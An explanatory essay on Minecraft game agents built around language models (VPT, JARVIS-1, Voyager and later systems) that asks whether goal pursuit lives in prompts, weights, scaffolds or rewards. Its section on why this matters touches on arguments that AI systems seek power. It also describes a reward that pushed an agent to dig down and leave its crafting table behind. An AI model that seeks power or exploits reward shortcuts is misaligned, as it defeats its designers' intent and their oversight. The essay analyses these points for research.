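# Game agents driven by language models, and where their goal pursuit resides

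## What these agents are, and where a goal could be located in one

A game agent is a program that plays a video game without a human player. It repeatedly receives information about the state of the game and returns a move. Since 2023, researchers have built many of these agents around language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned in training. Developers train the model to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions. Many language models can also read images.

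A language model by itself turns one input into one output and then stops. The input, called the prompt, is all the text and images the model receives at the time of use, including any goal written there. To make a character that walks around and mines iron, engineers add a scaffold, sometimes called a harness. This is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop and provides a memory, tools and stock passages of prompt.

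The agent also needs a controller, which turns an intermediate aim such as "chop down a tree" into key presses, mouse moves or game commands. Engineers can write a controller by hand or train one. A trained controller is a policy, the general name for a trained network that maps what an agent observes to what it does next.

Three agents show the range of designs. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes short programs and Mineflayer, a library of ready-made commands, moves the character, so the agent never presses a key. *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents another Minecraft agent, which pairs a language model with a trained controller. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the most recent of the three, a version of the company's Gemini model trained to output both its reasoning and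 its key presses from a single network.

All three appear to pursue a goal, but it is much less obvious which part of the system is responsible.

### Minecraft's crafting chain

Minecraft has no fixed ending. A player starts with no items in a randomly generated world of blocks and can do almost anything, but the better tools all come from one chain of recipes.

Hitting a tree for a few seconds yields a log. One log makes four planks, two planks make four sticks, and four planks make a crafting table, on which the player can build larger things. Three planks and two sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. Three cobblestones and two sticks make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player smelts the ore into iron ingots in a furnace, which takes more cobblestone to build and fuel to run. Three ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe, which the player needs to mine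 diamonds deep underground, among lava and enemies. Three diamonds and two sticks make the diamond pickaxe.

A practised human usually needs more than 20 minutes for all this, or about 24,000 actions at the game's 20 steps per second (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*).

Everything on the chain before the diamond pickaxe is a subgoal, an intermediate aim that matters because it serves a larger one. Researchers like the task because an agent that completes it must have achieved a dozen or so subgoals that were of no use in themselves. The task is weaker as a test because Minecraft's recipes are all over the internet, so a language model can recite the chain from its training data without working anything out.

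### One task, two designs

Suppose the task is "get a diamond pickaxe". One way to do it uses no language model at all.

VPT, which Baker and colleagues developed at OpenAI, is a single trained policy. The team first recorded the screens and key presses of people paid to play Minecraft. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a helper network that infers which keys a player is pressing at a given moment from the video frames before and after it. They then ran the helper network over roughly 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web to label them with actions, and trained the policy on the labeled videos to predict the player's next action from the frames so far.

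The resulting policy chopped trees, made planks and occasionally built a crafting table (0.19 per hour of play, against 5.44 for the human players), but it did not make tools. So the team tuned it on videos of the opening minutes of the game, then applied reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward, over more than a million ten-minute games. In its summary of the project, OpenAI says it rewarded every item along the way to make the task manageable.

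Baker and colleagues drew up the list of rewards by working backward from the diamond pickaxe and adding what each item requires. They then added a few extras, such as torches, that they expected to be useful.

| Item | Points for each | Number that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 |
| Plank | 1/20 | 20 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 |
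| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 |
| Iron ore | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit |

Each item has a base value of 1 (wood and stone), 2 (coal), 4 (iron) or 8 (diamond). The team divided that value by the number of the item a player needs, so that the agent would not spend the game collecting planks. Collecting the needed number of every item earns 40 points. The best version of the agent reached 25, and it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Nobody had reported a success before, and human players given the same goal and time succeeded in 12% of games.

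This agent gets no instructions while it plays. Twenty times a second, the network receives a small picture of the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no written list of subgoals. It gathers logs, makes planks from them, and then makes a crafting table because, in training, the actions that produced each item were soon followed by points. If anyone chose the subgoals, it was the designers, when they wrote the table above. The agent's play alone cannot show whether the network also contains some internal marker for "the next thing to get".

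JARVIS-1 handles the same task differently. A user types the goal. The scaffold then assembles a prompt from the goal, the character's inventory and location, a description of the surroundings, and plans that worked before on similar tasks. The language model (a GPT model from OpenAI) returns a plan written almost like computer code: mine 3 logs, craft 12 planks from them, craft 4 sticks, craft a crafting table, and so on. In another call, the same model goes through the plan line by line and works out what the inventory would contain after each step. In an example in Wang, Cai and colleagues' prompts, this check catches a plan that calls for a wooden tool without first making a crafting table.

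The scaffold then passes on the steps for execution. For steps that involve mining, a policy called STEVE-1 receives a short phrase and produces the key presses. For crafting and smelting, the agent uses a direct "craft" command that the researchers provided, and the game software carries it out without key presses.

In JARVIS-1, the language model picks the subgoals, STEVE-1 presses the keys for digging, and a shortcut does the rest. STEVE-1 is a version of VPT that was fine-tuned (trained further on new data) to follow short text instructions. The two designs therefore use much the same kind of network for low-level control and differ in what is built on top of it. JARVIS-1 also has the higher published success rate on the diamond pickaxe, though under easier game settings.

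### Three marks of flexible goal pursuit

"Pursues a goal" is a loose phrase. Water running downhill could qualify on a generous reading. Flexible goal pursuit is a narrower notion, with three marks that an observer can check from outside:

1. The agent takes on new goals without retraining.
2. It changes its means when something blocks the way.
3. It stops when it has reached the goal.

A chess program shows why one sign of goal pursuit is not enough. It adapts to its opponent's moves and stops at checkmate, but no one can instruct it to pursue a different goal, such as losing in forty moves.

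VPT is hard to direct toward a new goal. Baker and colleagues write that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks", and a preliminary attempt to train it on the videos' closed captions made it only weakly steerable. Changing its goal required another round of training. With JARVIS-1, a user can change the goal by editing one sentence, and the agent was tested this way on more than 200 tasks.

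The second mark applies when a pickaxe wears out halfway down a mine, or when the character reaches iron ore with the wrong tool. The sensible response is to drop the current step but keep the aim it served, and return to an earlier step in the chain.

Stopping once a goal is reached is a sign of goal pursuit that people tend to forget, and it depends heavily on the details of training. Baker and colleagues put no limit on the reward for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, so that the agent would keep mining after its first success. They also deleted video frames in which the human player did nothing, because early versions of the policy stood idle most of the time. Nothing in this training teaches an agent to stop. The SIMA Team, by contrast, included moments of inaction in the training data so that SIMA 2 would stay still after finishing a task, and in some of their tests an agent fails if it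 performs too many actions after succeeding.

The three marks describe behaviour, and none requires an inner life or even an inner representation of the goal. Largely unrelated parts of a system could together produce all three.

### Five places to look

A goal could be located in the text of the prompt. Changing "diamond pickaxe" to "stone sword" in JARVIS-1's prompt changes what the agent does, even though its weights, loop and controller stay the same. If the goal existed only in the prompt, it would be an input to the system, like an address that a driver types into a navigation device.

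A goal could also be located, less visibly, in the language model's weights. The prompt only names an item, and the model's disposition to treat that as an instruction and break it into steps comes from training. Training might also leave tendencies that appear whatever the prompt contains. These would be goals in a stronger sense, since editing the prompt could not remove them.

A goal could also be located in the scaffold, the code that surrounds the language model. A language model on its own returns a plan and stops, so it does nothing more if the plan fails. The apparent persistence of JARVIS-1 depends on a loop, written by a programmer, that feeds the failure back to the model and asks for an explanation and a new plan. When an agent seems to refuse to give up, part of the reason may be an instruction to repeat until done.

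A trained controller may have habits of its own. After learning to imitate videos of people playing, VPT chopped trees and hunted animals as they did, without being given a goal. A controller with such habits could revert to them whatever instructions the planner sends. Voyager's hand-written commands have no such habits.

Last, the goal could be in the reward signal used in training. Unlike the other candidates, this signal is gone by the time the agent plays. Only its effect on the weights remains, and that effect may not match what the designers intended. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready. But this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs a crafting table to make the next item, the stone pickaxe. The reward for collecting cobblestone therefore encouraged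 behavior that made the next step harder, even though the step was meant to lead to it.

Much of the agent's competence came from imitating human players on video, and reinforcement learning built on it. An agent trained from a random network with the same rewards never learned to collect logs reliably. When the team removed a penalty that kept the policy close to its imitation-trained starting point, the agent got no further than the crafting table.

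These five places are not fully separate, and most likely several contribute to goal pursuit at once. In SIMA 2, the planner and the controller are the same weights, so two of the five places are the same.

### Why the location matters

Some arguments that AI systems will seek power go roughly as follows. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so a system that pursues such a goal will tend to seek both. These arguments depend on the premise that the system pursues goals in the first place and, in some versions, also on the premise that machine-learning training produces goal-directed agents by default.

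If the goal pursuit of game agents comes mostly from the prompt and the scaffold, the assumption looks weaker. Training would then produce something more like a capable component. An agent would exist only because people chose to build one around it, and they could change its goal by rewriting text. If the goal pursuit comes from the weights, the assumption has more support and the problem is harder to fix, since developers would have to find the tendency and train it out.

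A strong model running in a persistent loop can still do plenty of damage pursuing a goal that somebody typed into its prompt. The goal's location affects who decides that the agent will have one and what it takes to remove it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on where an agent's goal pursuit resides. Demonstrations show what an agent can do but rarely isolate the part responsible. Skills that an agent writes and stores as programs can be read line by line. When a plan fails, the agent has to respond to something the plan left out, and researchers can trace which part produced the response. The most direct evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component and measure the effect on performance. Agents that combine planning and control in one trained network can show whether the pursuit persists without a separate planner. Systems in which a language model judges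 success or supplies the reward raise the question of what part the training signal plays. Long public playthroughs by language models are messier than experiments but run for far longer. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to replace the three marks with a number.

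## A demonstration: Voyager, which sets its own tasks in Minecraft

Unlike JARVIS-1, which needs a user to type a goal, Voyager sets its own tasks. Its scaffold prompts GPT-4 to propose a task and then to write a program that carries it out. The scaffold runs the program in the game, prompts GPT-4 to judge whether it worked, and then requests another task. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service and never changed its weights, so whatever looks like goal pursuit in Voyager comes from GPT-4 as OpenAI supplied it, from their prompts, or from the surrounding code.

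### How the next task gets chosen

The call that produces a task, which Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum, has a prompt that includes a goal written by the researchers. The goal is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide variety of tasks, and end up better at Minecraft than anyone else. The prompt then describes in text the character's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, along with nearby blocks and creatures, the type of terrain and the time of day. It also lists the tasks completed so far and the tasks that failed. GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, adds questions and answers about the game, with a Minecraft wiki as an optional reference.

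The prompt then gives eight rules. GPT-4 has to answer with a single short phrase such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". The task should be novel and interesting but not too hard for the character's current resources, and it should repeat an earlier one only if necessary. The rules forbid shelters, even at night, because the character should keep exploring. They also forbid placing, building, planting and trading, because nobody can confirm such tasks from a text description of the character. In the sample answer that ends the prompt, the inventory is empty, so the task is to obtain a wood log, the first step in crafting.

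Voyager also controls how much information GPT-4 receives. The prompt starts with only basic items, equipment, nearby blocks and position. Nearby creatures are added after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and health, hunger and time of day after fifteen. This schedule steers the agent toward basic skills first.

Within these bounds, the choice seems to follow the surroundings. In one run the character crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle and ended up with cactus and bamboo. In another it started in a snowy area and collected snowballs and spruce logs. Some of this may be incidental, since a character picks up whatever it digs, but no programmer listed those items in advance.

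### From a task to a program

GPT-4 writes programs in JavaScript, using Mineflayer commands such as "walk to this point" or "craft this item". Mineflayer also provides the character's health, inventory and surroundings as data, so the agent needs no vision.

Wang and colleagues wrote a handful of larger functions by hand on top of Mineflayer. One of them, *mineBlock*, finds blocks of a named kind within 32 blocks of the character, walks to them and collects them. Others craft an item, smelt ore, kill a named animal or monster, or explore in one direction until they find something. The prompt shows GPT-4 how the functions work and instructs it to use them instead of the lower-level commands. A program to mine iron can therefore be a few lines long, and most of the skill of moving the character through the world is in code that people wrote. Voyager also keeps each program that works, and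 the prompt includes up to five of these from earlier tasks.

### A shovel, an axe and four attempts

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task is to craft a stone shovel. The first program fails because the character has no sticks and no planks to make them from. The crafting function posts messages in the game's chat saying that the character needs two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel.

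The scaffold copies the chat and the failed program into the next prompt. GPT-4 then returns a longer program that counts the sticks and, if there are fewer than two, counts the planks. If there are too few planks as well, it chops an acacia log and cuts it into planks. It then crafts the sticks and the shovel.

Chat messages of this kind, which the researchers call environment feedback, help when a program runs but doesn't complete its task. Other programs crash. One of GPT-4's programs tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft because acacia planks make an ordinary wooden axe. The crafting function stopped with an error that identified the invalid item and the line of code. The next program used the same planks and specified a wooden axe.

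The remaining kind of feedback comes from a separate GPT-4 call, which receives the task and the character's state and returns success or failure, with advice if the attempt failed. On success, the scaffold stores the program and requests a new task. On failure, it passes the advice to the next attempt.

The scaffold allows four rounds of this. If the fourth fails, it adds the task to the list of failures and prompts GPT-4 for a different one, though GPT-4 may propose the failed task again later. The limit matters because GPT-4 sometimes proposes impossible tasks. For example, it proposed crafting a copper sword, which Minecraft didn't have at the time, and without the limit the agent could have spent the rest of the run trying to make one.

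Voyager does well on the three marks of flexible goal pursuit. It takes on dozens of new tasks per run without retraining, changes its program when something blocks the way, and moves on once a task is done. But much of this comes from ordinary code. The researchers wrote the messages that report a shortage of planks and set the limit of four attempts per task. The outermost loop in their published pseudocode has no exit, so Voyager keeps pursuing "diverse things" indefinitely, even though it stops pursuing a shovel once it has one. GPT-4 contributes an important step in the middle, turning a message about missing planks into a program that gets them.

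### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, with 160 iterations per run. An iteration is one round of writing and running code, so each run had time for at least 40 tasks. They compared it with three general methods for making a language model act repeatedly, all using GPT-4:

- **ReAct** alternates written reasoning with actions.
- **Reflexion** adds a step in which the model comments on its own failures.
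- **AutoGPT** has the model split a large goal into subgoals and work through them.

Each of the three received the goal "explore the world and get as many items as possible". The tool columns below give the average number of iterations an agent needed to make its first tool from each material.

| Agent | Different items, by run | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
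| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | never | never | never | never |
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | never | never | never | never |

Voyager obtained an average of 63 items, 3.3 times as many as its best competitor, AutoGPT. The only diamond tool in Voyager's item lists is a sword. Voyager also covered 2.3 times the distance of the other agents, which tended to stay in one area.

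The AutoGPT row needs some caution. The tool results list iron tools in all three runs, yet the item list for the first run contains no tools. The reported average of 135 iterations with a spread of 103 is also impossible if every run stopped at 160, so some runs may have continued past that cap. The paper uses these averages to calculate that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster, so those figures are rough at best. The gap in items does not depend on these averages.

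In a further test, the researchers chose the goals themselves. They emptied the character's inventory, moved it to a new world and asked for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager, which kept its stored programs and used GPT-4 to break each goal into subgoals, obtained every item in all three attempts, in about 20 iterations on average. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT obtained none of the four within 50 iterations.

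### Same weights, very different behaviour

The four agents all used GPT-4 and had nearly the same goal, but one reached diamond and another finished a run with dirt and a piece of dripstone. If goal pursuit came from GPT-4's weights alone, they should have performed about equally well.

Reflexion is the most informative comparison because it received the chat messages, the error reports and the verdicts of the same GPT-4 checker, so the main things it lacked were the stored programs and the curriculum. The stored programs cannot explain most of the gap, because a version of Voyager without them still made iron tools in every run, so the main remaining difference is the curriculum. GPT-4 could work out that it should get a log and could write a program to do so, but when told only to "get as many items as possible", it did not reliably do both. It needed a separate call that asked for one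 small, checkable task at a time.

AutoGPT split the goal into subgoals and did better than Reflexion, but it judged poorly when a subgoal was complete. Wang and colleagues' version counted a subgoal as complete if the program ran without an error, so a program that searched for iron, found none and ended normally would pass.

The comparison is imperfect because the same team built both sides. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT were methods for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. They had also put work into Voyager's own prompts, including the eight rules and the schedule that hides information early on. A team that set out to make AutoGPT good at Minecraft might have closed some of the gap by changing its scaffold and prompts, which would also support the view that these matter.

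The weights matter too, since Voyager found far fewer items when GPT-3.5 wrote the code in place of GPT-4. The earlier comparison held the model fixed and varied what surrounds it, so it can only measure what the surroundings contribute.

### What the demonstration leaves open

The clearest result is that Voyager's pursuit of iron tools cannot be a habit it learned from training in Minecraft. Wang and colleagues trained no network on the game and gave Voyager no recordings of play and no rewards. VPT, by contrast, learned from 70,000 hours of video and still needed a table of rewards before it could make a diamond pickaxe.

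However, GPT-4 had been trained on text about Minecraft. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how language-model agents discover tools, uses Voyager to illustrate why this matters. To obtain rotten flesh, a player has to encounter a zombie, recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh, and then kill one. The second step is trivial for GPT-4, but a newcomer would have to find out what zombies drop. Much of what Wang and colleagues call discovery is closer to retrieval followed by competent execution. This matters less for the question of goal pursuit, since an agent can pursue a goal with knowledge it already has, but Voyager's choice of subgoals may owe a lot to the many guides that list them in order.

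The setup also made the game easier for Voyager. If the character died, it came back nearby with its inventory intact, and Mineflayer reports blocks hidden behind solid rock, which a human player could not see. Each agent had only three runs, so a single diamond sword is very weak evidence of how often Voyager would make one.

Voyager sets its own tasks, but that description is misleading about the overall goal they serve, which came from people. GPT-4 chose to fish or to smelt copper in response to a prompt with instructions to do something novel and not to build a house.

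### Successors with eyes, or with more hand-written skills

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) came close to testing that last point. It replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that reads images, and gave every call a screenshot from the character's point of view. The rewritten prompts changed the goal to "build as many diverse things as possible", dropped the ban on building, and added a rule that the character must carry at least 16 blocks of dirt for scaffolding.

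Over 12 runs of 50 iterations, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures, mostly simple ones such as poles and walls. In a separate test with five set structures, it succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts, and the automatic checker also passed two incorrect pyramids. When the agent had the new model and the screenshots but kept the old goal, it went on gathering resources as before. So the shift to building came from the rewritten text, as one would expect if the top-level goal is in the prompt.

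The old prompts did not transfer well to GPT-4o. The agent needed 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with 6 for the original Voyager, and it made an iron one in only two of three runs. Smyth and Suglia suspect that Wang and colleagues' wording suited GPT-4 in particular. Even in the version with the fewest changes, Smyth and Suglia had to add a rule to the prompt that a crafting table should be one of the first goals, a subgoal that GPT-4 had apparently been able to supply itself.

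Other successors went further in this direction and gave the agent predefined skills. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) lists two Mineflayer agents from 2025, ADAM, which chooses among 47 hand-written skills, and ODYSSEY, which has 183. MINDcraft, also from 2025, has a predefined library too, and in the construction tests of *MineCEraft* (2026) it follows building instructions given to it. These agents may be more dependable, but they are less useful as evidence about where goals come from. Researchers have also applied Voyager's loop outside Minecraft. *SimSkill* (2026) describes an agent that accumulates skills the same way for traffic simulation.

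*EviCraft* (2026) reverses the 2023 comparison by putting six language models into one Minecraft agent with identical prompts and tools, so that only the weights differ. It runs each model five times from each of ten starting worlds, whereas Wang and colleagues had three runs in all.

### Does a newer model still need a curriculum?

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) rebuilt Voyager around a current model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and ran it for 30 game days on hard difficulty. Only 1 of 30 agents made diamond tools. The same model was also run in a plain loop that plans, writes a program and reads the result, with no curriculum module, stored skills or lasting memory. In that loop, 16 of 30 agents made diamond tools. Voyager's agents died 229 times each on average, often in the same place for the same reason, compared with 28 times for the plain loop. In the paper's own system, agents set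 themselves a goal each morning and share what they learn, and 24 of 30 made diamond tools.

One explanation is that the newer model does the curriculum's job unaided, and the separate module only hinders it. Another is that Voyager depended on its hand-written functions. Yuan and colleagues gave all their agents a lower-level interface without ready-made routines for gathering or smelting. They also ran every agent in a single world, and this time a rival team had to adapt Voyager. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

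A run at Google DeepMind is evidence for the first. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a new world with plain Mineflayer and a one-paragraph objective to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Reaching the dragon takes many more steps than making a diamond pickaxe. The researchers supplied no curriculum, skill library or game advice. The agents divided up the work in the game's chat, wrote 2,783 programs and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

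They persisted in a way that Voyager's four-round limit would not have allowed. The characters died 605 times, and the fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and worked out that a player could climb a stack of dirt beside each pillar and punch the crystal. The dragon died 39 minutes after the team destroyed the last of the ten crystals.

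This was one run on easy difficulty, and Faldor and colleagues point out that the model already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer. The agents also had a scaffold, though not one designed for games. They had standing instructions to verify the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. Voyager's checker, skill library and list of failed tasks did these jobs in 2023. Deciding what to do next no longer needed its own module, though people still chose the dragon as the goal.

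## Skills stored as readable code

Voyager saves every program that its checker accepts in what Wang and colleagues call the skill library. JARVIS-1 also remembers past successes, but it stores them as plans rather than executable code. Voyager's library is an unusual source of evidence because anyone who reads JavaScript can see in it how Voyager smelts iron, which nobody can find out by inspecting GPT-4's weights.

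### From a working program to a stored skill

When the checker accepts a program, the scaffold sends the code to GPT-3.5 and asks for a description of at most six sentences that omits the program's name. Another OpenAI model turns this description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Developers train such models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "catch a salmon" and "go fishing" should get similar lists although they share no words. The scaffold stores the program in the library under the embedding of its description.

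For each new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion about how to do it. The scaffold combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, embeds the combined text, finds the five stored programs whose descriptions match it most closely, and copies them into GPT-4's prompt. In a test of 309 searches, the right program came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

GPT-4 can call any of the five skills by name in the program it writes, which lets it build larger skills from smaller ones. In the following invented example, the library already contains *getCoal*, and the new task is to make torches.

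```
function getCoal():                  # already in the library
    if inventory has no pickaxe:
        makeWoodenPickaxe()
    explore until coal ore is nearby
    mine(coal ore, 1)

function makeTorches():              # newly written
    if inventory has no coal:
        getCoal()
    if inventory has no stick:
        makeSticks()
    craft(torch)
```

If the run succeeds, *makeTorches* also enters the library, and a later program that needs torches can call it in one line. The prompt encourages this by telling GPT-4 that other programs will reuse its functions and instructing it to check for required items instead of assuming the character has them.

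### What a reader finds in the code

Wang and colleagues published five of the skills. One of them, *craftWoodenPlanks*, searches the inventory for any of seven kinds of log and calls another skill, *mineWoodLog*, if it finds none. It then crafts planks of the matching wood.

The program has a bug that makes it fail unless the character is already carrying a log. After mining a log, it doesn't search the inventory again, so it still has no log on record, cannot determine which planks to make, and fails at the crafting step. The character was presumably carrying a log when the checker accepted the program, since a program needs only one success to enter the library. Another of the five, which mines a kind of deep rock, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the character has one, despite the instruction in the prompt.

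A reader can find both faults in the code without running the game. Finding a comparable weakness in a trained controller such as VPT would, in practice, require watching it play in the right circumstances.

### Robot programs before Voyager

Before Voyager, Liang, Huang and colleagues, a robotics team at Google, had a language model write code to control robot arms in *Code as Policies* (2022). Their prompt contained a few commands, each followed by a Python program that carried it out. Given a new command, the model wrote a new program, which could call ready-made functions for detecting objects and moving the arm.

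The model could also call functions that did not exist yet. For "stack the blocks in the empty bowl", it might write a program that calls *stack_objs_in_order*. The software would detect the missing function and prompt the model to write it, then check the new function for other missing functions in the same way. Liang and colleagues pointed out that these functions could accumulate into a library, and that people could read and modify the resulting behaviour because it was code.

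They tested the method on simulated multi-step tabletop tasks. When both the instructions and the objects were new, it succeeded in 80% of trials. A language model that planned in ordinary sentences succeeded in 64%, and a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations never succeeded. But on spatial tasks it had seen in training, the trained policy succeeded in 97% of trials, compared with 89% for the method.

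Liang and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not tell in advance whether a program would be correct. Voyager deals with this by running each program before storing it. Minecraft is also an easier setting than the physical world. *Beyond NL2Code*, a 2026 survey of models that combine code and images, identifies the main difficulty for robots as the gap between discrete, symbolic code and continuous, uncertain physical movement. In Minecraft, Mineflayer's ready-made commands bridge most of that gap.

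### The library in a new world

If the library contains Voyager's competence, it should also help a different agent. Wang and colleagues' new-world test also included Voyager without the library and AutoGPT with it. The table gives the average number of iterations, with a maximum of 50, and the number of successful attempts in brackets.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT |
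|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) | never |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | never |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | never | never |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) | never |

The last two columns show that skills can be transferred between agents as text. Without retraining, AutoGPT completed three of the four tasks at least once when given another agent's programs.

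The second and third columns limit how much we can conclude from this. Without the library, Voyager took 6 to 17 more iterations per task but still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts. GPT-4 can therefore rewrite most of what the library stores when it has to. The library saves time and may make the longest task more reliable, though one failed attempt is weak evidence for that.

AutoGPT with the library also did much worse than Voyager without it, with 4 successes to Voyager's 11. GPT-4 split the task into subgoals for both agents in this test, so the curriculum cannot explain the difference. A more likely cause is AutoGPT's weak check of whether a subgoal is complete, since good programs are of limited use to an agent that cannot tell when one has failed.

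The transfer was also easy because both agents used GPT-4 and the stored programs rely on hand-written functions that Wang and colleagues supplied. The test does not show how useful the library would be to a different language model.

### Is the goal in the code?

One of the published skills, *catchFiveFishSafely*, is a good test of how much a reader can learn about goals from code. The skill checks for a fishing rod and calls *craftFishingRod* if there is none. It explores until it finds water, walks to the edge and casts the line five times. If something interrupts a cast, it leaves that cast out of the count and tries again.

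The program has a goal of a sort. It gets a missing tool, persists after an interruption and stops after five catches, so it shows two of the three marks of flexible goal pursuit on a small scale. It may persist too much, because its search for water has no limit, although the prompt forbids infinite loops. In a dry region, the character would keep looking until some other part of the software stopped it. All of this is visible in about forty lines of code and doesn't depend on what GPT-4 wants, if it wants anything.

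The missing mark is the ability to take on a new goal, since this program can only catch five fish. The code also doesn't contain the reason for catching them. It would be identical whether the fish were meant to feed a hungry character, supply a cooking task or add a new item to the collection.

The decision to use the fishing program happens outside its code. The curriculum has to propose a task to which fishing is relevant, the search has to rank the program among the top five, and GPT-4 has to call it instead of writing its own. The top-level goal of discovering diverse things is also readable in the curriculum's prompt, but the step from that goal to "catch fish now" happens inside GPT-4.

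If *catchFiveFishSafely* were deleted, the agent would probably take a few extra iterations to get fish the next time it needed some. Rewriting the curriculum's prompt could mean the agent never uses the program again. When Smyth and Suglia changed the agent's goal from discovering things to building them, its activities changed even though nobody had edited a skill.

A skill library contains some evidence about the agent's goals, because it records which tasks the agent has completed. But the agent pursued those tasks under one prompt, so they are a poor guide to what it would do under another.

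### Skill files for general-purpose agents

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced a similar mechanism, called Agent Skills, for agents that work on a computer. Each skill is a folder with a text file that contains a name, a short description and instructions. Some folders also contain scripts. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main harnesses handle these folders. At the start of a session, the harness puts only the names and descriptions into the prompt. It loads the rest of a skill only after the model decides that the skill applies. The model chooses from the descriptions itself, whereas Voyager used an embedding search to make the shortlist.

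The format spread quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, including some duplicates. It also tested whether skills help on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and office work, each with an automatic test of the result. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills that people had written and selected raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

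The gain from skills was largest in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7), probably because models can already carry out more of the standard procedures in mathematics. Skills written as exhaustive documentation added only 0.7 points. Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, for instance by prescribing a complicated procedure where the agent's own simpler approach would have worked.

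Skills that the agents wrote for themselves did much worse. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

| Harness and model | Success without skills | Human-written skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

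In the failed runs, Li and colleagues found skills that the agent never opened, skills that contained confidently stated mistakes, and agents that spent effort on writing skills at the expense of the task. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, agents with self-written skills scored only 1.3 points lower than agents with none, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The size of the penalty therefore seems to depend on the details of the test, but self-written skills did not help in either edition. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports a similar result for investment tasks. Agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of episodes, excluding one model, but the skills rarely improved accuracy.

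Voyager's skills were also self-written, and they helped, probably because Voyager stores a program only after it has worked in the game. In the original version of the SkillsBench test, as *CoEvoSkills* (2026) describes it, the agent wrote its skills before attempting the task, and nothing outside the agent checked them.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones that produced these results. Dong and colleagues plan to test more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, but have so far published only the design.

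### The same file, opened or ignored

Unlike a Voyager program, a skill file usually explains when to use it, but this does not determine whether an agent will. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same 79 skills and 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill. In the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill on 97% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 32%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose to 65% in the Codex harness. The skill files were identical throughout, so the differences came from the model weights and the harness.

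Agents did not always follow a skill after opening it. Even the best combinations then carried out only about 64% of the prescribed steps, weighted by importance.

Li and colleagues found that agents usually did open the relevant skill, so the problem is not universal, but it seems to get worse with scale. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills, and most of the benefit disappeared when the collection did not include the skills people had selected for the task.

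### Unsafe skills

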